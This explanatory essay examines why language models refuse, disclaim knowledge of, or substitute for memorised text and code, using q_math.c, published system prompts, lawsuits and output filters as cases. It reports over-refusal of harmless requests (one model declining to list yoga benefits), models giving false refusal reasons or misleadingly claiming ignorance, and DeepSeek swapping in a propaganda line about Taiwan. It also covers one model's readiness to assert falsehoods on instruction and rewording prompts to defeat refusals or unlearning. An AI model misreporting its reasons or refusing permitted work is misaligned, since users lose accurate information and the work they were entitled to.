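# Why language models refuse or disclaim knowledge of memorised text and code

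## What memorising a text means, and how a model may answer when asked for it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, some of which it can reproduce word for word. But a user who asks for a known passage or piece of code often gets a refusal, a summary, an apology, or a statement that the model does not know the text. These answers are hard to interpret because several unrelated causes lead to the same words.

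Suppose a user asks a chat model for the complete file q_math.c from the game Quake III Arena, word for word and including the comments. The game's developer published the source code in 2005 under an open-source licence, and copies of the file are widely available online. The model answers that it cannot reproduce the file exactly because it has not memorised it, and offers to explain what the code does. This answer may be true, but training may also have taught the model to give it whenever someone asks for a long existing text, whatever its weights contain. The user therefore can't tell from the answer alone whether the model has memorised the file.

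### How a model writes a text

Models read and write text in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the length of a token as about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, so a page of code is several hundred tokens long.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token. A model fresh from this stage is a poor assistant. Given the first lines of q_math.c, it tends to carry on with more code, because that is how such documents continue. Post-training then uses example answers and people's ratings of the model's replies to teach it to follow instructions and to decline some requests. Post-training does not erase what the model learned in pretraining. Carlini (2025), in *What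 my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, recounts that he and his co-authors got ChatGPT, a fully post-trained product, to output text from its training data.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has made public, gives by far the highest probability to the next fragment of the first Harry Potter book, then to the fragment after that, and so on down the page.

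How the software picks matters a good deal. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Chat products often draw at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities, which is why the same request can bring different answers on different tries. (Even with the randomness turned down to zero, Anthropic warns, identical inputs can give different outputs.) The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

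P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model samples each token and the correct one always has a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce a 50-token passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will succeed about once in 200 attempts. The odds fall quickly with length, so even at 0.999 per token, a 10,000-token file comes out perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would reproduce the same file every time. Whether a model can reproduce a long source file therefore depends partly on its decoding setting, which many users never see.

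The model produces the sentence "I don't have that file memorised" by the same process. Post-training has made it more likely to answer a request for the file with an opening like "I don't" than with the first token of the code. The model does not search its weights for q_math.c before answering, though its answer may still correlate with what they contain.

### In the training data, memorised, extractable

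Anthropic correctly states in a public notice on how it trains its models that they "do not store text like a database". Nobody can point to the place in the weights where a given file sits, and according to Lemley and Cooper, even the people who build models typically do not know which pieces of text a model retains. But training can make one continuation so probable that the model reproduces the original text anyway. Researchers call this memorisation, a technical term that implies nothing about human memory.

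Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights encode that piece. Extraction occurs when the model reproduces the piece in its output. One could therefore make three separate claims about q_math.c: that the file was in the training data, that the model has memorised it, and that someone can extract it. Each of the last two claims requires the one before it but does not follow from it.

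Two books show how far apart the first and second can be. Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy (a 99.2% match) of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. Lemley and Cooper report that they tried a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which they know was in Llama's training data. Prompts of various lengths produced a plausible imitation but nothing close to the real text. The imitation contained the names James Stark and Sandman Slim, which were not in the prompt, so the model had retained some information about the book, though no one could show that it had retained the sentences. Earlier estimates of how much training text models memorise range from 0.1% to 10% of sequences, and each is specific to one model, dataset and method.

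A model can memorise a text that no user could realistically extract. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to 50-token stretches of books it trained on, and compares them with stretches of similar text it cannot have seen. The unseen text sets the threshold for counting a stretch as memorised, which fell between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. A stretch with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is above that threshold, so there is good evidence that the model has memorised it, but a user would need roughly a billion billion attempts to see it once. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable" for text that the model is nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of tries. They also point out that failing to extract a text is no evidence that it was missing from the training data,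 which matters to anyone investigating a refusal.

A model can also reproduce text without having memorised it. A chatbot may be repeating a sentence that the user typed in, or the text may be predictable. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found that the model Pythia 6.9B completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appeared in a single training document, but so did an earlier copy of the model, saved before training had reached that document. Partly to exclude such accidental matches, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they call it extraction.

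A model may memorise some parts of a file and not others. Repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely, and some parts of q_math.c are repeated more often than others. The licence notice at the top also appears in the release's other files. One short routine, which computes inverse square roots quickly, is famous among programmers and appears in many articles. A model could well have memorised those two pieces exactly and retained only the gist of the rest. If it then said "I don't have that file memorised", that would be true of the whole file but misleading about the routine, which is probably the part the user wants.

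### Six kinds of answer

| Answer | What it might look like for q_math.c |
|---|---|
| Recitation | The licence notice, then the code, through to the last line |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't reproduce the full file because it is under copyright." |
| Claim of inability | "I'm not able to output complete source files." |
| Disclaimer of knowledge | "I don't have that file memorised." |
| Substitution | "Here is q_math.c:", followed by plausible routines that the real file does not contain |
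| Output cut off midway | The licence notice, a dozen lines of code, then an error or nothing |

Researchers have classified refusals before, usually for other purposes. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides them into cases where the model cannot comply and cases where it should not. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four classes, based on the reason the model gives: no reason, lack of capacity, the provider's policy, or the wrongness of the request. Its capacity class includes missing tools, missing access and limits of knowledge. That works for studying how models refuse harmful requests, but here it would group "I'm not able to output complete source files" with "I don't have that file memorised". Only the second is a claim about what the weights contain. *SHIELD* (2024), which does deal with copyrighted text, uses an even coarser measure. Its refusal rate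 counts stock phrases of apology, inability, restriction and offered summary without distinguishing between them. A high rate shows that a model often withholds text, but not why.

Li and colleagues classify a response by the text it actually provides, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. This rule is worth adopting in full, since the same thing happens with book text. In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) asked seven chat models for passages from 20 copyrighted and 20 public domain books. In a sample they checked more closely, about 3% of GPT-4's outputs included a refusal to provide a copyrighted text and still contained more than 160 characters of it. GPT-4 also sometimes claimed that a public domain book was protected by copyright while giving its correct publication date in the same answer, so its stated reason for refusing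 was false.

Many answers belong to more than one row of the table. In that same check, on GPT-4 and Llama 2, only 56% of outputs fell into a single category, and a common mixture was a refusal with a summary attached. The reply in the q_math.c case combines a disclaimer of knowledge, a claim of inability that supposedly follows from it, and the offer of a substitute. Substitution is the easiest answer to misjudge, since an invented file can look right to anyone who isn't comparing it with the original.

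### Four explanations

A model may refuse to reproduce a text it has memorised because a rule forbids it. Developers can train the model to decline requests for long existing works, or tell it to do so in the system prompt, which a provider or developer places before the user's conversation. The model could produce the text, but training or instructions have made another reply more probable.

The model may also start to produce the text and be stopped by a filter, which is separate software that checks the output on its way to the user. Google Cloud lists a stop code named RECITATION among the reasons why generation can end, next to codes for safety and for reaching the length limit. A developer who calls the model from a program can see that code, but an ordinary user may see only part of an answer. A cut-off does not prove that the model was reciting from memory. In a post on Google's developer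 forum headed *finishReason*, a developer describes a legal assistant whose answers kept stopping with this code while it summarised contracts and court reports that its users had uploaded. Much of that text was in the prompt, so the model could have reproduced it without having memorised it.

The third possibility is that the weights hold the text but the request fails to bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) call this a lost key in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, and measured how often it happens with short facts, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage in which it originally appeared. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when the questions came in other forms and the models answered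 without working through intermediate steps. For long texts, Carlini similarly reports that a prompt with 500 words of the surrounding text recovers training data much more easily than one with 50. A request that only names q_math.c supplies none of the file's text. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a text from a finished model, can also leave the text stored but harder to retrieve. When the Stanford AI Lab researchers tested three unlearning methods on 90 memorised passages, small changes to the prompt recovered 10 to 15 more tokens of the original.

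Last, the weights may not contain the text. The file may never have been in the training data, or it may have left only a general impression, as *Sandman Slim* seems to have done. We can't infer from the high storage rates for facts that a model has stored q_math.c, because a fact is a name or a date, while the file is thousands of tokens in a fixed order.

The reply "I don't have that file memorised" could come from any of these four sources. An honest model with nothing stored would give it. A model might also give it if training had rewarded it for declining to reproduce long texts and it happened to learn this wording. The reply fits equally well with a model that has stored the file but cannot get from its name to its first line, since for this request that model behaves like one without the file. A filter is the least likely source, because filters tend to leave fragments and error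 codes, but a provider's software could replace blocked text with a stock sentence.

There is some evidence that the two kinds of refusal are similar inside the model as well as in their wording. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals of unsafe requests. For each kind, they measured how the model's internal state shifts between a question it refuses and a closely matched one it answers. The two shifts had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at their closest, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Features specific to one kind of refusal emerged mainly in the later layers of the network. Son and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model commits to refusing before it settles on the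 grounds. They kept only questions that all six models refused or answered as intended, so their cases are more clear-cut than a request for famous open-source code, which a model might plausibly decline on either ground.

Counting outputs is ambiguous in the same way. Mueller and colleagues point out that a model that reproduces little copyrighted text may be withholding it because of copyright or may just be bad at reproducing text, and they used the public domain books to tell the two apart. In matches longer than 160 characters, GPT-4 reproduced on average about 775 characters per copyrighted book and about 33,000 per public domain book. OpenGPT-X, a small European model, reproduced almost nothing of either. GPT-4 was evidently withholding some copyrighted text, while OpenGPT-X had probably memorised little of either kind. The comparison is imperfect because excerpts of public domain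 books are likely to be more common in training data, so part of GPT-4's gap could reflect what it had memorised.

Several causes can also act together, and one can hide another. Suppose a model has a rule against printing whole files, and has memorised the famous inverse square root routine exactly but the remaining code only roughly. The rule produces the disclaimer. Someone who gets around the rule will see the routine word for word and invented code for the rest. They might conclude from the routine that the disclaimer was a lie, or from the invented code that it was true. If there is also a filter, it might stop the output partway through the routine.

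## The written rules that tell models to withhold text and code

A user who gets a refusal on copyright grounds can check whether the developer has published a rule that covers the request. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps, with the date of each change. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. These rules have gaps. For example, Anthropic's detailed rule against reproducing lyrics and book passages does not mention source code such as q_math.c.

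### Anthropic's rule on lyrics, poems and passages

In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German-language page that gives the prompt in English, Anthropic tells the model not to reproduce "song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, in whole or in part". The prompt dates from 1 September 2026, when Fable 5.1 was the company's most capable generally available model. The banned parts include the last lines, a chorus, and a melody written out note by note. The ban still applies when users paste in a song one line at a time and claim to have written it. The model should offer to describe or analyse the work instead.

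After one refusal, the model should also refuse narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of that conversation. If a user tests a refusal by asking for a whole poem, then a stanza, then a single line, the later refusals may follow from the first and add almost no evidence, so each attempt needs a new conversation.

Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. Anthropic's examples are a Shakespeare sonnet, a Keats ode and the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria. The model must rely on its own knowledge of a work's date, regardless of what the user claims, and decline when it is unsure. A model could therefore refuse to recite an obscure poem from 1910 that it has memorised perfectly, because it doesn't know when the poem was published.

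The 1929 cut-off only roughly matches copyright law. In the United States, copyright in works published in 1929 and 1930 had expired by 2026, so the rule blocks some poems that Americans may freely copy. In many other countries, the term depends on when the author died. The prompt allows T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* because it was published in 1922, but Eliot died in 1965, so British copyright in the poem lasts until the end of 2035.

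The ban covers passages from books, but the exemption names only lyrics and poems, so it leaves out old prose. Read literally, the prompt requires the model to refuse to recite the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. This may be a drafting accident, since the prompt's next paragraph, on pictures, exempts public-domain works in general. A model that follows the rule's evident purpose would recite the opening anyway. If a model refuses, the prompt's wording is enough to explain why, without supposing that the model failed to memorise one of the most quoted sentences in English.

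The text rule also makes no exception for text that people have permission to copy. The model should decline to reproduce a passage from an article even if it was released under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy it on certain conditions. Whether the model should decline depends on the type of text and, for verse, its age.

The copyright rules cover computer code only when it is used to produce images. The model may not write code that draws a known cartoon character or a company's logo, because the result would copy a protected picture. Apart from a ban on malicious code, which is a safety rule, nothing in the prompt restricts reproducing a program's text. q_math.c is not a lyric, a poem, or a passage from a book or article, so a model that refuses to reproduce it on copyright grounds is not applying the rule as written. However, a request for the file's inverse square root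 routine "as printed in" a particular article would arguably be a request for a passage from an article.

### Other Claude models have other prompts

The rule does not apply to every Claude model. The Claude Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026, published in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026, in Indonesian and English), has no paragraph on lyrics or passages, and neither does the version of 30 October. The November version instructs the model to decline only when helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm. Reciting a pop song would hardly meet that standard. Two Claude models available in the same autumn therefore had quite different published instructions about the same request.

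New models also come out often. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. To find the right prompt, an investigator needs to know the exact model and the date of the refusal, so a screenshot labelled only "Claude" is not enough.

The model named on the screen may not be the one that answers, because Anthropic's safeguards redirect some queries from the Fable models to Opus 5. Anthropic gives cybersecurity as an example and says the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Someone who asks Fable for security code may therefore get an answer from Opus 5, whose published prompt has no lyrics rule.

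A rule missing from the published prompt may still have been in force. The published prompts cover the Claude website and mobile apps. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its agents for programming and office work. He also found signs of unpublished instructions in the main app. Fable 5.1's replies to him included detailed rules for when it would end an abusive conversation, although its published prompt no longer mentions this. When he asked where the rules came from, its reply was that the app adds further blocks of instructions depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, and it could have learned such rules in training, but separate blocks for separate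 features are plausible.

Some of the unpublished instructions may concern copyright. The Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 prompts both mention an "ip_reminder", one of several notices that Anthropic may send to the model during a conversation. The "ip" presumably stands for intellectual property, but the prompts do not include the reminder's text.

Anthropic's constitution is more general than the prompts and describes how Claude should act and why. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not to help infringe them, while recognising that analysis, parody and brief quotation are often legitimate. This is looser than the Fable 5.1 prompt, which rules out even a song's last lines. A model with no specific rule in its prompt might still refuse to reproduce a whole novel because of the constitution, but it would have little reason to refuse one sentence of the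 novel, and even less to refuse q_math.c, whose licence lets anyone copy it on certain conditions.

### Safety rules cover different texts

A separate paragraph in both prompts bars malicious code. Claude should not write, explain or work on malware, exploits for software vulnerabilities, fake websites, ransomware or viruses, even for education. It may tell the user that the Claude app does not permit this work even for legitimate purposes.

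This rule applies regardless of who owns the material, even if it is already public. Mirai's author posted the source code for the program, which hijacked cameras and home routers to attack websites, online in 2016. Copies have been easy to find ever since, but a model that follows the prompt should still decline to reproduce it. Anthropic explicitly tells its models not to justify helping with weapons on the grounds that the information is already public. Copyright rules, by contrast, depend on who wrote a text and when, so they can restrict even a harmless love song for decades.

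An investigator can use this difference to work out which rule, if either, caused a refusal. Neither of Fable 5.1's rules covers a harmless poem from 1850, so if the model refuses to recite it, the cause is probably something else. The same is true of q_math.c, which contains vector arithmetic for a video game. Only the copyright rule covers the lyrics of a current hit, and only the safety rule covers Mirai's source code. Both rules could cover a chapter from a recent book on writing exploits, so a refusal to recite it wouldn't show which one was responsible.

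The Fable 5.1 prompt also instructs the model to say that it doesn't know, rather than guess, when it has no real basis for a web address, figure, name or other fact. This could lead a model to disclaim knowledge even when no copyright or safety rule applies. If asked for a source file that it can't recall, a model following the instruction would say so instead of inventing code. However, the instruction concerns facts rather than long texts, and a model might apply it too cautiously to a file that it could reproduce.

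### The rules at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has also kept copyright and safety separate from the start. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, lists respecting creators and their rights as one rule and avoiding information hazards as another. The full text of that version allowed models to discuss copyrighted works and quote short snippets of them. It always allowed public-domain text, with a Shakespeare sonnet as the example. Models were to decline requests for copyrighted lyrics and offer a summary.

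The large revision of OpenAI's Model Spec in February 2025 kept creators' rights separate from the restrictions on hazardous information. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists them as separate rules at the highest level of authority. The Spec makes an exception for hazardous text that the user supplies and asks the model to transform, for instance by translating it. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prompt is stricter about songs, since it does not allow users to feed in the lyrics line by line.

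OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) adds that the "Stay in bounds" chapter should cover every reason the company wants its models to refuse a request. So if an OpenAI model refuses to reproduce q_math.c and no rule in that chapter applies, the company did not intend the refusal. The rule on creators' rights is a doubtful basis for refusing this file, because the rights holder has already agreed to copying under the licence's terms.

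An unintended refusal is still quite possible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of how the models behave. Training can lag behind the Spec or teach a model things that contradict it. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave unexpectedly in a new situation. If a model has seen many examples of refusing lyrics and none of reciting open-source code, it may learn to refuse long existing texts of any kind, and then refuse q_math.c, even though nobody at OpenAI wrote such a rule.

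Google has published less about how its models should handle such requests. Its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids using the products to violate others' intellectual property rights. This rule applies to users and does not describe how Gemini should answer someone who asks for a poem. Developers who see the stop code RECITATION cannot tell from it which texts Google's filter covers. Meta likewise binds users of its Llama models through an acceptable-use policy. When people run downloaded Llama weights on their own computers, the conversation includes no system prompt from Meta.

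The table applies the published texts to six requests. For OpenAI it uses the wording of 2024.

| Requested text | Claude Fable 5.1 prompt | Claude Opus 5 prompt | OpenAI Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics of a current hit | Decline | No specific rule | Decline and offer a summary |
| An ode by Keats | Allow | No specific rule | Allow |
| A page of *Pride and Prejudice* | Decline, if read literally | No specific rule | Allow |
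| A recent article under a Creative Commons licence | Decline | No specific rule | Unclear; the author has permitted copying |
| q_math.c | No specific rule | No specific rule | Unclear; the licence permits copying |
| The source code of Mirai | Decline | Decline | Decline if it counts as an information hazard |

### Lawsuits over song lyrics

Anthropic's rule lists lyrics first, and the company has particular reason to worry about them. In October 2023, the music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in a case now known as *Concord v. Anthropic*. They alleged that the company had trained Claude on their lyrics without permission and that Claude reproduced them for users.

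In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that resolved part of the publishers' dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply similar ones to new models. The publishers could report failures, and Anthropic had to investigate them. Anthropic could change how the guardrails worked as long as they did not become materially less effective.

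The agreement gave Anthropic a lasting legal reason to stop its models from reciting lyrics, but it did not require a paragraph in the system prompt, which may explain why Opus 5 has none. Its guardrails could be in its training, in unpublished instructions or in a filter, so the published prompt alone does not show that Opus 5 will recite a song on request.

In late August 2026, news broke of another suit, by Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, over training on databases of song lyrics. The Fable 5.1 prompt followed within days, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence, though Anthropic has not confirmed a connection. The prompt's text also supports his inference. The published prompt for the previous model, Fable 5, lacked the paragraph, and the new one goes into unusual detail about choruses and melodies, as one would expect if lawyers had music publishers in mind.

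Other facts make the link less certain. The agreement in *Concord* was more than a year and a half old by then, so Anthropic had agreed to stop its models from reproducing lyrics well before the new suit. The new text also covers cartoon characters, logos and album covers, which a dispute over lyrics would not explain. Willison himself suggests that Fable may have become good enough at drawing with code for this to be a problem. Anthropic also did not add the paragraph to the Opus 5 prompt when it revised that prompt in October and November, although the suit was already public. The new suit may well have affected the wording or the timing, but Anthropic probably did not start restricting lyrics because of it.

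All of this pressure concerned songs. It explains why a model would refuse to reproduce a chorus, but it gives no comparable reason to refuse a file released under an open-source licence.

### Declining without pretending not to know

A model that follows these rules has to refuse some requests for texts it has memorised, but the developers' published standards are fairly clear that it may not do so by claiming ignorance of them.

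In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid even white lies, as well as false impressions created by technically true statements. When Claude declines a task, it should say so rather than present a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort, but it does not always have to give its reasons. Claude may therefore refuse to reproduce a text without explaining why, but it may not pretend not to know the text as a polite way of avoiding an argument about copyright.

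The Fable 5.1 prompt is consistent with this, since the model should offer to describe or analyse a text that it declines to reproduce. That offer would make little sense if the model claimed never to have encountered the text. For pictures, Anthropic includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the example, the model names Sonic, says that it can't draw him, and offers an original character. Willison tried the same request and got almost the same reply. A model that claims not to know a famous song so that it can avoid reciting it is therefore departing from its published instructions.

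OpenAI's position is similar but rests on different rules. The Model Spec lets a model refuse without giving its reason, but tells it not to make up a false one. Truthfulness is a default, which according to OpenAI only an explicit instruction can change. The company has also promised never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity or related principles. That promise does not cover every app that other companies build on its models. A developer who wanted to avoid copyright complaints could write a system prompt telling the model to deny knowing any song lyrics. If a model in such an app disclaims knowledge, an investigator should therefore try the same request in ChatGPT, where OpenAI's promise applies.

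Models do not always meet these standards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some circumstances it more often follows system-prompt instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. Users therefore can't tell from the published norm whether a particular disclaimer is sincere, especially when someone else has written the system prompt. The finding does not show that the model feigns ignorance of texts when nobody has told it to.

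The norm rules out deliberate pretence, but a model can be wrong about what it has memorised without pretending. "I don't have that file memorised" could be false and still honest in the sense that the constitution requires, if the model has no better information about itself. "I can't reproduce that" is ambiguous, because it can mean that the speaker lacks the ability or lacks permission. A model that uses it to mean that it lacks permission has not lied, though many users will think it lacks the ability.

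There are good arguments for letting models withhold their reasons for refusing. The child safety rules in the Fable 5.1 prompt, for example, tell the model to state the general principle but not which words triggered the refusal or where the limit is, because Anthropic is concerned that such details would teach people how to rephrase the request. The same instruction covers the model's reasoning, so reading the reasoning would not necessarily reveal the trigger either. Similarly, under the copyright rule on pictures, a model that declines to draw a character should not explain what made the character recognisable or list the features it is leaving out. The rule on lyrics and passages contains no such instruction, but the same argument applies to some extent, since a user who learns that the word "lyrics" triggered a refusal can leave it out.

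A model may also give a wrong reason for refusing, as GPT-4 did when it told Mueller and colleagues that a public-domain book was under copyright. Refusing without giving a reason would at least not have misled anyone about the book's copyright status.

However, a user who asks for q_math.c and is told only "I can't help with that" doesn't know whether to point out the licence, look for the file elsewhere or stop using the model as a source. If the model names copyright as its reason, the user can check the licence and challenge the refusal. The model can give this reason without revealing which words triggered the refusal, and Anthropic's hedgehog example does roughly this.

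## How refusals are produced: training, system prompts, classifiers and output filters

When a user asks for q_math.c, any of several layers can keep them from getting the file. Training shapes the model before the request arrives. The system prompt comes next, and a classifier, a small program that sorts messages by type, may cause a warning to be added. After the model writes its reply, a filter may check it before the user sees it.

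Training, system prompts and warnings affect what the model writes, so the user sees their effects as ordinary sentences in the model's usual style. Filters run outside the model and tend to return an error message, a stop code or nothing.

### Refusals learned in training

Post-training gives a model a tendency to refuse requests that resemble the ones it learned to decline, not a list of forbidden works. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) found that, in 13 open-source chat models, refusal of harmful requests depended on a single direction in the model's internal activations.

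A model's internal state at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these positions for harmful and harmless requests in 13 openly available chat models. In each model, they found one direction in the space on which refusal largely depended. When they suppressed it, the models rarely refused harmful requests, and when they strengthened it, the models refused harmless ones. One model declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could cause harm, although the researchers' intervention had caused the refusal.

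Later, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions that can each produce refusals. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a model's internal representation of harm from the signal that makes it refuse, so a model can refuse a request that it does not represent as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found different directions for eleven categories of refusal, but strengthening any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

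If requests for existing texts work the same way, one shared mechanism largely determines whether the model refuses, and the wording is determined later. That would fit Son and colleagues' interpretation that the refusal is determined before the grounds for it. This is an extrapolation, because Arditi and colleagues used harmful requests, and a request for a song or a source file may work differently.

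A refusal learned in training is part of the model's weights, so users should see it in the chat app, through the API (the interface by which programs call a model directly) and in other companies' products built on the same model.

### When the stated reason is wrong

In the summer of 2025, Dai, Lurie and colleagues sent 3,121 Wikipedia articles to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model, each after the words "repeat after me:" (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). Each prompt contained the whole article, so a refusal could not be due to a failure of recall.

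The models returned most of the articles. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of them, GPT-5 1.2%, and DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. These models are now old and the rates will have changed, but the reasons given in their refusals are still instructive.

Some of the refusals cited copyright, but this was not a good reason to withhold the articles, because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy them with attribution and the user had just pasted them in. Other refusals stated that an article described events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, and that the model could not verify it. Repeating a text does not require verifying it, and the same models repeated many other articles about equally recent events.

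GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals, more than any other reason. It declined to repeat the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its "extraordinary length", yet it repeated more than 380 longer articles. When Dai and colleagues cut refused articles to their first 19,000 characters, the model repeated some and refused others again, still citing length. Length probably played some part in the Uyghur refusal, since the article was longer than 97% of the collection, but it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 also described the passage as sensitive, which may be closer to the real cause.

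A model may refuse a request on one attempt and not on another. Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 a few of the articles another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the earlier rounds. The earlier result may have been chance, but Dai and colleagues think the model had probably become stricter about abortion in the meantime. At a refusal rate of 75%, a single attempt would produce no refusal a quarter of the time, but five attempts in a row would produce none only about once in a thousand.

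Some failures to repeat the text did not look like refusals. When asked to repeat an article on Taiwan, DeepSeek produced different text that called the island an "inalienable part of China". Models also agreed to repeat an article in full, then stopped partway and asked whether to continue. Filters don't usually produce such a question, so a filter probably didn't cause the stop, though a user could easily think it did.

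Not all error messages are about copyright. GPT-5 sometimes responded with an invalid-prompt error that cited safety, a message not listed in OpenAI's API documentation. DeepSeek returned an error reading "Content Exists Risk", even though the request was correctly formatted. It used such errors for Chinese prompts but occasionally apologised in words for English ones, so the same provider can refuse the same article in two different ways.

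### Instructions and warnings that the user does not see

A refusal caused by the system prompt looks just like a trained one. The clearest way to tell them apart is to leave out the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) states that updates to the published prompts do not apply to the API. If Fable 5.1 declined to recite a poem from 1950 in 19 of 20 new conversations in the app, but in only 2 of 20 API calls with no system prompt, the app's instructions would be the most likely cause. If it declined about as often through the API, training would be the better explanation.

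This comparison only works if the API call is bare. A coding tool that calls Claude through the API usually supplies its own long system prompt, so a refusal inside the tool may come from instructions that neither Anthropic nor the user wrote. The app may also have web search, memory or personal preferences switched on, any of which can change the answer.

Warnings are harder to isolate because they come and go within a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the Korean-language page for the prompt, the company may send the model a reminder "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". Anthropic appends its reminder for long conversations to the end of the user's message, where the model can read it but the user cannot. Anthropic may deliver the "ip_reminder" the same way.

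That reminder is older than the detailed rule on lyrics and passages. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 already lists it, but the refusal rules in that prompt do not mention lyrics, poems or books. If Opus 4.7 declined to recite a song in the app, an unseen reminder might explain the refusal, but the published rules would not. Anthropic tells the model that it will never send a reminder that reduces the model's restrictions, so that the model can distrust any user who forges one.

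The timing of a refusal may indicate that a reminder caused it. For example, a model might discuss q_math.c for ten messages, then change its tone and refuse when the user writes "word for word". If the user rewords that message in a new conversation, the refusal disappears. This pattern only suggests a reminder, because trained refusals are also sensitive to wording. The published prompts don't establish whether API calls are free of such reminders.

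### Filters that check the output

The relevant kind of output filter compares the model's output with a collection of known texts. It has no access to the model's weights and can't determine why the model produced that output.

Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, which describes the format of Gemini replies, defines RECITATION as a code for stopping a reply because the content "may be a recitation from a source". The format lists separate reasons for blocking a prompt before the model writes anything. These include safety and attempted jailbreaks but not recitation, so the RECITATION code always concerns the output. Replies can also include citations that give the address, title and licence of the source for a particular passage, so Google can label matching text as well as stop it.

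The record of a blocked reply can help show whether a filter or the model itself produced the refusal. In *finishReason*, the post about a legal assistant that worked on its users' own documents, the content field was empty, but the usage record counted 347 output tokens, so the model had evidently been writing when the filter stopped it. A refusal in the model's own words would have arrived as text with a normal stop code. The accompanying message gave a possible resemblance to "existing copyrighted works" as the reason.

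A filter that compares replies with existing texts does not take permission into account. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a developer describes a system for reading text from documents to which the company held the rights. The developer stated this in the prompt, described the job as text recognition and fixed the output format, but the filter still blocked the replies. The prompt was addressed to the model, which was already complying, rather than to the filter.

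Filters can also change without notice. *RECITATION just started out the blue* describes how a developer, Martin_Phee, had put 24,000 PDF files through Gemini 1.5 Flash, 3,000 of them on the previous day without trouble, when RECITATION errors suddenly became common. The prompt had not changed. The files were freely available on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, and the source given for the match was a patent application that the developer wasn't using. A change on Google's side seems likelier than an unusual set of files that day. Companies reuse wording across official filings, so a filter can match a passage to a document that neither the user nor the model was using.

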